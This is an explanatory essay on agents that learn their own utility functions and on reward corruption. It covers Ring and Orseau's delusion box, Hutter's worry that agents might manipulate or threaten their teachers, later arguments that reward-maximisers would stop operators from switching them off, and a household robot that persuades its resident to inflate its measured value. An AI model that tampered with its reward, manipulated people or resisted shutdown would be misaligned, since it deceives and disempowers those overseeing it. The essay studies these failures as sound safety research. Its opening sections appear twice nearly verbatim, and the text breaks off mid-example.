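# Agents that learn and revise their own utility function, and whether they can be kept from corrupting the source of reward

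## Agents, utility functions and the source of reward

Researchers often describe an AI system as an agent, which acts on its surroundings, observes what follows, and picks each action by how good it expects the results to be. A utility function defines "good" by assigning a number to every possible outcome, and the agent acts to make the expected number as large as it can. In the simplest designs, a programmer writes the function once and it never changes. That is fine for chess but much less promising for a machine that should serve people, because people are poor at writing down what they value, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued from psychological evidence in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

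In one line of research, the agent learns its utility function from experience and revises its estimate as it learns more. Dewey's 2011 value learner, for instance, keeps a pool of candidate utility functions and weights them according to the evidence. Any such agent needs a source of evidence about value, such as a person who answers questions, a group of people who give marks, a sensor, or a scoring program. Hibbard's term "reward generator" can cover all of these. The reward generator is part of the world the agent acts on, so changing it may be easier for the agent than doing what the generator was meant to measure.

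### Histories, predictions and values

Most of the proposals share a mathematical framework that Marcus Hutter set out in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to the environment and receives an observation oₜ. The history h = (a₁, o₁, ..., aₜ, oₜ) records all the actions and observations so far. The notation ha means h followed by a further action a, and hao means ha followed by the resulting observation o.

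The agent also has an environment model, ρ, which assigns a probability to every history. From it the agent obtains ρ(o | ha), the probability of observing o if it takes action a after history h:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σₒ′ ρ(hao′)

The sum runs over every observation o′ that might follow the action. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the example of a program that emits 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. This program gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. An agent that learns its model compares many such programs by how well they fit the actual history, initially giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter's agent, AIXI, keeps every program consistent with its history and weights each by 2^(−length). No computer can carry out that calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal.

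The last ingredient is the utility function u(h), which gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent cares about later steps as well as the present one, but discounts them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today. Two equations, applied in turn, give the value v of a history and of an action:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

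v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first equation adds the present utility to the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages over the environment's possible responses. The calculation resembles a chess player's search through moves and countermoves, except that each response is weighted by its probability. After history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest v(ha).

This framework puts few limits on what an agent can aim at. As Hibbard pointed out, a utility function can represent any preferences over histories that are complete (the agent can compare any two histories) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). But the framework assumes that the agent cannot die, has all the computing power it needs, and keeps the same utility function. Agents capable of self-modification, meaning changes to their own program, need a wider framework.

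### Reward from outside and utility from within

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and error, each observation combines ordinary information about the world with a number called the reward. The agent's utility is the latest reward. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of the early 2010s worked this way, with the game score as its reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses, is that maximising the expected sum of such a signal can capture everything we mean by a goal.

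Hibbard distinguished a reward supplied by the environment from a utility that the agent computes for itself. Reinforcement learning researchers treat the reward as part of the problem, because the environment supplies it and the designer builds an agent to collect it. For someone building an agent to help people, the utility function is part of the solution, because the designer chooses it. This difference matters for safety because whatever sets the reward signal also sets a reward-maximiser's utility, and the agent can set it itself if it can reach the signal. If an agent has its own utility function, tampering with an incoming reward value doesn't change that function. But the function still needs inputs, and if those inputs are only observations, much of the weakness returns.

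### Hutter's worry about teachers

Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening the human teachers who give them. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) takes this passage as its starting point. Hutter expected the problem with any successful AI, not just AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us.

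Hutter was less worried about agents that tamper with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist because the long-term consequences are catastrophic, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. He kept roughly to this view in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), where he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded for a mixture of battery level, bodily condition and marks from teachers. In a list of social questions, he asked whether the robot would hack its reward system and answered "Likely no", since death would cut its long-term reward short. The same list asked whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but he gave no argument that it would refrain.

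In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) wrote that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how its reward is provided. As a remedy, they proposed a variant of AIXI that relies on a human mentor less and less over time. Under a formal assumption, this agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward.

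### The delusion box

Part of the reason to doubt the comparison with drugs had come a decade earlier, when Ring and Orseau formalized the idea of a hacked signal in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box". The inner environment produces an observation, oₑ, which passes through the box before reaching the agent. The box runs a program d that the agent supplies as part of its action, so the agent receives d(oₑ). The box represents any way a real-world agent might tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

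In the argument, whether a reward-maximising agent would use the box depends on how two courses of action compare. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects while leaving the box alone.

- If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, it gets 1 when the box exists and, at worst, 0 when it does not. The value of this course is at least P.
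- If it leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ when the box exists. Suppose, generously, that it gets a perfect 1 when there is no box. The value is then at most P·r̄ + (1 − P).

The first course is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns an average of 0.5 by honest work switches to the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 switches at about 91 per cent. For any honest average below 1, the threshold is also below 1, so an agent that is nearly certain the box exists will use it. Because the comparison strongly favours honest work, an agent may in fact switch at a lower probability.

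Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to become nearly certain, raising P as high as their argument needs. This assumption could fail, because a cautious agent might never try the relevant actions. Hibbard also noted that their arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs, but that they apply to any environment model ρ, not just the one AIXI uses.

Giving the agent its own utility function does not automatically help. Ring and Orseau considered a goal-seeking agent, which scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal and prefers to reach it quickly. This agent will use the box to give itself the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and a string of four observations would satisfy it, their bound implies that the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁶, which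 is under 2 per cent. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by correctly guessing its next observation, uses the box to make its observations predictable.

Only one of their four agents abstains. The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and a box that plays back the agent's own program has nothing to teach it. Ring and Orseau concluded that this design might suit a general intelligence best. Hibbard was unconvinced, I think rightly

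## Agents, utility functions and the source of reward

Researchers in artificial intelligence often describe an AI system as an agent, which acts on its surroundings, observes what follows, and picks each action by how good it expects the results to be. A utility function defines "good" by assigning a number to every possible outcome, and the agent acts to make the expected number as large as it can. In the simplest designs, a programmer writes the function once and it never changes. That works for chess, but it is much less promising for a machine that should serve people, because people are poor at writing down what they value, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) argued from psychological evidence in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

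One line of research therefore lets the agent estimate its utility function from experience and revise the estimate as it learns more. Dewey's 2011 value learner, for instance, keeps a pool of candidate utility functions and weights them by the evidence. Any such agent needs a source of evidence about value, which might be a person who answers questions, a group of people who give marks, a sensor or a scoring program. Hibbard's term "reward generator" can cover all of these. Because the reward generator is part of the world the agent acts on, changing it may be easier for the agent than doing what it was meant to measure.

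### Histories, predictions and values

Most of the formal proposals build on the mathematical framework in Marcus Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each discrete time step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to the environment and receives an observation oₜ. The history h = (a₁, o₁, ..., aₜ, oₜ) is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. The notation ha means h followed by a further action a, and hao means ha followed by the resulting observation o.

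The agent also has an environment model, ρ, which assigns a probability to every history. From it the agent obtains ρ(o | ha), the probability of observing o if it takes action a after history h:

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σₒ′ ρ(hao′)

The sum runs over every observation o′ that might follow the action. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a toy program that emits 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. An agent that learns its model compares many such programs by how well they fit its history, and gives shorter programs more weight at the outset. Hutter's agent, AIXI, keeps every program consistent with its history and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. No computer can carry out that calculation exactly, so AIXI serves as a theoretical ideal.

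The last ingredient is the utility function u(h), which gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent cares about later steps as well as the present one, but discounts them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today. Two equations, applied in turn, give the value v of a history and of an action:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

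v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first adds the present utility to the discounted value of the best next action. The second averages over the environment's possible responses. Together they work like a chess player's search through moves and countermoves, except that the responses are weighted by probability instead of chosen by an opponent. After history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest v(ha).

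This framework barely restricts what an agent can aim at. Hibbard pointed out that a utility function can represent any preferences over histories, as long as they are complete (the agent can compare any two histories) and transitive (they never run in a circle). But the framework assumes that the agent cannot die, has all the computing power it needs, and has a fixed utility function. Describing agents capable of self-modification, meaning changes to their own program, requires a wider framework.

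### Reward from outside and utility from within

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. Each observation the agent receives contains information about the world and a number called the reward, and the agent's utility is the latest reward. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of the early 2010s worked this way, with the game score as its reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising the expected sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by a goal.

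Hibbard distinguished reward supplied by the environment from a utility function that is part of the agent's own definition. Reinforcement learning researchers treat reward as part of the problem, which the environment sets and the designer builds an agent to solve. For anyone trying to build an agent that helps people, the utility function is part of the solution, because the designer chooses it. This choice matters for safety because whatever controls the reward signal controls what a reward-maximising agent counts as success, and the agent itself may be able to reach that signal. An agent that computes its own utility has no external reward signal to intercept, but its utility function still needs inputs. If those inputs are only observations, much of the weakness returns.

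### Hutter's worry about teachers

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent that gets its rewards from human teachers might increase them by psychologically manipulating or threatening those teachers. He expected this problem with any successful AI, not just AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours could manipulate us. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) takes this passage as its starting point.

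He was less worried about agents that tamper with the reward signal directly. He thought AIXI would probably resist doing so because the long-term consequences would be catastrophic, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. He kept roughly to this view in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), where he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combined battery level, bodily condition and marks from teachers. He answered "Likely no" to whether it would hack its reward system, since death would leave it with little long-term reward. His list of social questions also included whether the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher, but he gave no argument that it would refrain.

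Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) wrote in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how its reward is provided. As a remedy, they proposed a variant of AIXI that relies on a human mentor less and less over time. Under a formal assumption, this agent eventually learns that intervening in the outside world will have no effect on its reward.

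### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already provided one reason to doubt the comparison with drugs. It formalizes the idea of a hacked signal by splitting the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box". The inner environment produces an observation, oₑ, which passes through the box on its way to the agent. The box runs a program d that the agent supplies as part of its action, so the agent receives d(oₑ). The box represents any way a real-world agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward.

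To determine whether a reward-maximising agent would use the box, the argument compares two courses of action. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects while leaving the box alone.

- If the agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, it gets 1 when the box exists and, at worst, 0 when it does not. The value of this course is at least P.
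- If it leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ when the box exists. Suppose, generously, that it gets a perfect 1 when there is no box. The value is then at most P·r̄ + (1 − P).

The first course is better whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 on average by honest work switches to the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 switches at about 91 per cent at the latest. The threshold is below 1 for any honest average below 1, so an agent that is nearly certain the box exists will use it.

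Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had already explored enough to become nearly certain, with P as high as the argument needs. A cautious agent might never try the relevant actions, so the assumption may not hold. Hibbard also noted that their arguments, though formal in style, are not complete proofs, but that they apply to any environment model ρ, not just AIXI's.

Replacing the reward with a utility function does not necessarily help. Ring and Orseau considered a goal-seeking agent that scores 1 when its observations show it has reached a goal, and prefers to reach it quickly. This agent will feed itself the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal. If actually reaching the goal takes ten steps but four fabricated observations would satisfy it, then by their bound the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁶, or less than 2 per cent. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores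 by correctly guessing its next observation, uses the box to make its inputs predictable.

Of Ring and Orseau's four agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the delusion box. It values observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and a box that plays back the agent's own program provides little such information. Ring and Orseau concluded that this design might suit a general intelligence best. Hibbard objected that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different aims chosen by humans. His objection seems right, because an agent that values only knowledge has no particular reason to be useful to anyone.

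Ring and Orseau observed that their reward-maximiser, unlike a human drug addict, keeps its capacity to reason. It overwrites only the reward and still receives the rest of each observation, so it can foresee danger. They then let the environment alter the agent's code, which makes a kind of death possible. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximiser behaved exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The possibility of death gave it a reason to protect the box, but not to stop using it.

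Later work extends this argument to human operators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that operators who notice the tampering might switch the machine off, so the best policy for collecting reward includes stopping them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a similar proof, in which rewiring the reward beats every policy without tampering because it guarantees a fixed high reward forever. The proof assumes that the tampered reward is more than twice any legitimate one, whereas Ring and Orseau needed to assume only that the average reward without tampering is below the maximum.

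### Altered observations and altered people

An agent that uses a delusion box alters its own observations without affecting anyone else. In Hutter's example, the agent instead threatens the teacher who provides its reward. Hibbard listed the first problem, self-delusion, and the second, corruption of the reward generator, as separate threats. An agent corrupts the reward generator when it raises measured value by changing whatever produces the evidence, here a person, instead of achieving what that evidence was meant to measure.

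Authors use the word "wireheading" for two different problems. It comes from experiments in 1954 by James Olds and Peter Milner, who wired levers to the reward centres of rats' brains; the rats pressed the levers in preference to eating. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves the term for manipulation of the measurement itself, as distinct from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as built but captures the designer's aim badly. A better-specified reward can fix the familiar kind, but wireheading in this sense calls for a design in which the agent cannot get control of its reward signal.

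The difference between a false observation and a changed person matters because a remedy for one may not fix the other. An agent that cared about accuracy would have grounds to avoid self-delusion, which makes its record of the world wrong. But its record can be perfectly accurate after a successful threat, because the teacher really did press the button. Hibbard himself had overlooked this second problem. In 2001 he proposed that AI should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and treat it as reinforcement. He later conceded that such a system might alter people so that they express more happiness.

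### A household robot

A small example lets us compare the proposals. A household robot serves one resident, who wants either gardening (G) or television (T). The robot thinks the two equally likely. It is only a fair gardener, so it can score at most 0.6 if she wants G, compared with 0.9 if she wants T. Serving the wrong wish scores 0. Asking her does not lower the score, and she answers truthfully. Only one occasion counts, so the discount has no effect.

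| What the robot does | Measured value | Value by her original wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gardens without asking | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Turns on the television without asking | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Asks, then does what she says | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Persuades her to say "television", then turns it on | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The third row follows from the value equations. If the robot asks, its model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The best action is worth 0.9 if she answers "television" and 0.6 if she gives the other answer, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If the robot persuades her, she is certain to answer "television". A robot that values outcomes by what she says she wants, however she came to say it, therefore expects 0.9 from persuading and chooses to persuade. But there was only an even chance that she originally wanted television, so by her original wishes the result is worth 0.5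 × 0.9 = 0.45, the same as if the robot had switched the television on without saying anything.

This robot would also have reason to use a delusion box. If the occasions repeated and the robot averaged 0.75 each time without the box, Ring and Orseau's threshold would be 1/(2 − 0.75) = 0.8. Once the robot was more than 80 per cent confident that the box worked, it would use the box to report perfect satisfaction to itself and stop helping the resident.

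Persuasion may change only what she says, or it may change what she wants, and the numbers in the table are the same in both cases. She may still want to garden but say "television" to be left in peace, which makes the 0.9 inaccurate. If she really does prefer television by the evening, the 0.9 is accurate for her present wishes, and the lower figure matters only if her earlier wishes still count. They may not always count, because a robot that truthfully mentioned the rain forecast might also turn her from gardening to television, and few people would call that corruption.

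A ban on revising the utility estimate would block persuasion, but it would also prevent the robot from learning what the resident wants by asking her. In both cases, the robot changes its estimate because of something she says. Every proposal therefore needs a condition that separates learning from corruption, allowing the robot to revise its estimate after asking her but not after persuading her.

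## Dewey's value learner and its pool of utility functions

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) let this condition depend on the probability distribution that weights his value learner's pool of utility functions. If an answer that the agent persuaded someone to give barely changes the weights, the agent gains little from the persuasion.

Dewey started from the statistician I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which extremely intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fared afterwards would depend on the machines' goals, so Dewey asked which kinds of agent could have suitable goals.

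### From rewards to observation utility

Dewey rejected reinforcement learning because, in the real world, it can define only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. He argued that this goal does not match human goals. Hibbard read Dewey as arguing that such agents will alter their environments to collect rewards whether or not they achieve what their designers intended.

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser replaces the reward with a utility function U that the designer writes. It chooses the action a that maximises

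Σₕ′ ρ(h′ | ha) · U(h′)

Here h is the history so far, and h′ is a complete history that extends h to a final time step, the horizon. The factor ρ(h′ | ha) is the probability of h′ if the agent takes action a now and follows the same rule afterwards. The agent gives each complete history a single score instead of adding up discounted utilities step by step. A reward-maximiser is the special case in which U adds up the rewards in h′. Despite the name, U can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because a history records both.

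This lets the designer choose any goal, but they still have to write it down in advance, which people do badly.

### The pool and its weights

The value learner predicts the future in the same way but replaces the single U with a weighted average over the pool. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σₕ′ ρ(h′ | ha) · Σᵤ P(U | h′) · U(h′)

The inner sum runs over every utility function U in the pool. U(h′) is how good the completed history would be if U were the right function, and P(U | h′) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in h′. The agent scores each possible future by its expected utility and weights the score by how likely that future is.

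The weights depend on h′, the history that the action brings about, rather than h, the history so far. If they depended on h, the agent would have no reason to learn. Suppose the household robot kept its weights at one half for gardening and one half for television. A history in which the resident says "gardening" and the robot gardens would score only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The robot would do better to turn on the television whatever she said, so asking her would not be worth even a small loss of utility. When the weights come from h′, her answer puts all the weight on gardening, and the same history scores 0.6.

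*Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this point with a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work, but it could find out with a little effort. Its present weights favor neither address, so finding out appears to bring no benefit. It delivers the sandwich sensibly only if it judges each plan by the weights it will hold afterwards.

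But the same feature makes manipulation possible. The robot's action helps determine h′, and h′ determines the weights, so the robot may be able to choose an action because of the weights that action would produce.

### The robot under two rules

The robot's pool contains two utility functions. One gives 0.6 to any history in which the robot gardens, and the other gives 0.9 to any history in which it turns on the television. Each gives 0 otherwise. Dewey's formula accepts any rule for P(U | h′), so we can consider two.

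Under a face-value rule, the robot puts all its weight on whatever the resident last said she wanted. Asking still scores 0.75, but persuasion moves all the weight to television and scores 0.9, so the robot persuades her.

Under a discounting rule, a statement that the robot induced does not change the weights. Asking still scores 0.75. After persuasion, the weight on television is still 0.5, so turning it on scores only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the robot asks. The rule can distinguish asking from persuading only because the history includes the robot's own actions, since the word "television" appears in the observations either way.

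A partial discount may not be enough. If a persuaded answer gives television a weight of q, persuasion scores 0.9q, which beats asking whenever q exceeds 5/6. The rule must also detect every form of persuasion available to the robot. If it misses even one method out of ten, the robot can use that method and expect the full 0.9, because it searches for the highest-scoring action.

So the safety of the design depends on P(U | h). Dewey claimed that designers can build a value learner to learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, so long as they give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function. He did not specify what should count as evidence. The pool must also contain the right function, or something close to it. If the resident wants to go for a walk and no function in the pool rewards walks, nothing she says can make the agent give weight to a function that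 does.

*Value learners and wireheading* suggests testing any proposed rule by supposing that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether pressing it would have positive expected utility by the AI's own calculation. The face-value robot would press it. As a remedy, the post suggests having the agent predict its future updates with a model that leaves out any influence of its actions on those updates. The model need not be accurate. The robot would then predict an even chance of either answer even after persuasion, so persuading and asking would both score 0.75. It would gain nothing from persuasion, but would have no reason to avoid it.

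### A fixed function that can still learn

Hibbard objected that the weighted average is itself a utility function:

u′(h) = Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

Under the face-value rule, for example, u′ gives 0.6 to the history in which the robot asks, hears "gardening" and gardens, and 0.9 to the history in which it persuades her and turns on the television. The designer could write all such values in a table at the start, discard the pool, and get a robot that behaves identically. Dewey's proposal is therefore equivalent to a single utility function that never changes. Hibbard concluded that designers may as well use u′ unless P(U | h) expresses some specific mechanism. He then proposed such a mechanism, which computes utility from the agent's learned model of its environment.

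The best reply is that a fixed rule can still describe learning. Someone who follows Bayes' theorem, for example, keeps learning although the theorem never changes. As the robot learns, its estimate of what the resident wants changes, and so does what it does next. The fixed function also has an advantage, because an agent that judges every future by the same u′ has no reason to block its own updates. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that do have such a reason. Even so, Hibbard was right that the pool adds nothing by itself, since all the learning is in P(U | h).

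Bayes' theorem also shows where a discounting rule could come from. Let "what she wants" mean the wish she had before the robot spoke, and suppose persuasion makes her say "television" whichever wish that was. Then the probability that she wanted television, given that the robot persuaded her and she said so, is

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

The robot already knew what she would say, so it learned nothing from hearing it. The discount follows from ordinary inference, without any special rule against manipulation. More generally, if the robot uses one consistent model of what she wants and what she will say, its present weight on television must equal the average of the weights it expects to hold later, whatever it does. Asking meets this condition because it is equally likely to move the weight to 1 or to 0. Persuasion under the face-value rule violates it because the weight is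 certain to move from 0.5 to 1.

According to *Value learners and wireheading*, Dewey mentioned that an agent with a well-behaved distribution cannot deliberately raise the probability of one of its utility functions. Later researchers developed formal tests of the learning process, partly because being unbiased on average isn't enough. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes a machine that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other. The rewiring need not favour either answer on average, but it makes the answers worthless as evidence of what people wanted.

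The theorem cannot determine which fact the weights should be about. In an example from *Learning and manipulating learning*, an agent has a prior over the state of a coin and updates on what it last observed. It can also pick up the coin, flip it and put it back. A prior and an update rule describe both looking at the coin, which seems like learning, and flipping it, which seems like manipulation. A commenter in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a discussion of a different value-learning scheme, gave the usual answer that the agent's actions must not causally affect the values. The values might, for instance, be fixed before the agent's first action.

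The resident's wish on waking satisfies that condition, but her wish in the evening may not. If the designer tells the robot to serve whatever she wants by evening, and persuasion does change what she wants, then by the same theorem all the weight goes to television and persuasion scores 0.9 again. The inference is correct in both cases, so the protection comes from the designer's decision about whose wishes count and from what time.

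### General utility functions for ideal agents

Hibbard's equivalence means that the value learner belongs to a wide class of ideal agents, each of which maximises some function of its whole history. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter worked out much of the mathematics for this class in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function. They were motivated partly by safety. AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so designers may prefer a utility function they can specify themselves.

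Some utility functions leave the agent with no best course of action. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a payment once, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. It should collect eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. They show that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Dewey's rule meets the requirement because nothing after the horizon affects the score. The theorem applies to the face-value robot as well as the discounting robot, and the face-value robot's optimal policy is to persuade.

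Some programs in AIXI's environment model stop producing predictions partway through a history. An agent with a general utility function needs a way to value what follows, which Dewey's formula does not provide. Researchers often treat the missing probability as a chance of death, so the designer must assign a utility to histories that break off, perhaps before the resident has answered. Wyeth and Hutter proposed treating it as ignorance instead. Their agent assumes the worst possible continuation, using a kind of average called a Choquet integral.

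The choice can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 at each step or try for a reward of 2, with an even chance each time that trying ends the interaction. A reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If the ending is death, always taking the safe reward is worth 1 and always trying for the larger one is worth only 2/3. If the agent is merely ignorant of what comes next, even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step, because this environment has no smaller reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky course is then worth more than 2/3, and on their figures it is worth 4/3, which is more than the safe one. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a better-founded way to redistribute the missing probability.

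No computer can run these ideal agents exactly, and *Value learners and wireheading* argues that value learners work badly when approximated. Suppose an agent saves effort by looking only N steps ahead. At the next step it will look one step further, at outcomes it currently ignores. It therefore has a reason to modify itself to look only N − 1 steps ahead next time, then N − 2, and so on. A reply to the post compares this agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. In two years he will still care about the next three, so he will worry about repayment. By his present standards, the best plan is to take the loan and find a way to stop his future self from worrying.

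## Hibbard's utility function computed from a learned model of the world

Dewey left designers to decide what counts as evidence about value. In 2012 Hibbard proposed that an agent should first learn how its environment works, then compute utility from the state of that environment as its model represents it. He used his dogs as an example. They were out of sight while he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He judged their happiness from a mental model of the world shaped by his observations. Because he wanted the dogs to be well, he had reason to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate. Watching a film on television did no harm, because he knew it was fiction and did not use it to update his beliefs about the dogs.

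### From history to model to utility

In the first step, the agent finds the single program that best explains its history:

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · ρ(q)

The argmax picks the program q with the largest product of P(h | q) and ρ(q). P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. ρ(q) is the weight the agent gives q before seeing any evidence, and it is smaller for longer programs. The toy program, which emits 1 with probability 0.8, gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.128. A program that just stores "1, 0, 1" gives them a probability of 1. But if the second program is four bits longer and each extra bit halves the weight, its weight is 1/16 of the toy program's. If the toy program's weight is set to 1, the products are 0.128 for the toy program and about 0.06 for the other, so the argmax picks the toy program.

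AIXI keeps every program consistent with its history and cannot be computed. Hibbard's agent needs only one such program, and *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) proves that a finite search can find it. A program that lists the whole history always explains it perfectly, so the agent can ignore any longer program. The search would still take far too long in practice, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

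The second step uses the internal states of the winning program. A program that predicts a household well might contain a variable for what the resident wants, although the robot never observes her wish directly. If z is one possible history of such internal states, then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, λ(h)) · u_λ(h, z)

The designer's function u_λ scores each possible internal history z, and the agent averages these scores, weighting each by the probability of z. Suppose the household robot's model gives a probability of 0.8 that the resident wants gardening. Gardening then has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and television has 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

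### Matching a goal to the model

The designer has to write the utility function before anyone knows what model the agent will learn, so the function cannot name a variable in that model. This is not a problem for chess, because the designer can supply the whole model in advance. For the physical world, Hibbard suggested a specification that the agent matches to some structure in its model once it has one. His example is a utility function that gives "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The specification might include Smith's name, address and photographs. The agent has to find what represents him in its model, and then what represents his health. Until its model is good enough, it follows a separate training function that rewards learning.

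The match can fail because the model contains nothing that fits the specification, or because it contains several things that do, such as two John Smiths on the same street. Hibbard accepted that the agent would then either fail or keep exploring in the hope of finding a match. The method cannot work in every environment, because a specification is an assumption about what the environment contains. Hibbard thought that designers who know the physical world could make safe assumptions about it. He left the matching algorithm to other researchers.

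A successful match can also fail later, because the agent keeps learning and λ(h) may switch to a different program with different parts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

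De Blanc's remedy is a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. A new state gets the utility of the old state it maps to, or a probability-weighted average if it maps to several. To find φ, his program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would without translating. The two models should also predict the same observations.

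He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

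The same map would translate a different goal less accurately. If the agent's goal had been to stand one cell from the right-hand end, the map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would then value standing in the middle about half as much as reaching its goal, which its designer never intended. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would be impractical for large models. Even for this small corridor, his search found several different local solutions.

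This problem particularly affects human values. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs. An agent chooses its model λ(h) by length and fit to the evidence, so the model may have no part that corresponds to John Smith. Hibbard acknowledged that the correspondence may change as the agent learns, but he gave no rule for updating it.

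### A world with one unseen variable

Hibbard supported his claim about self-delusion with two small worlds. The first has three variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, and false otherwise. With a probability of 1 per cent, a disturbance reverses the result.
- r takes the old value of s.
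- v takes the old value of r.

The agent sees s and v but not r. It also has a delusion box, which one of its actions switches on. Two other actions set what the agent then sees in place of s and v. The agent makes a guess with a further action, a. Its utility is 1 when a equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

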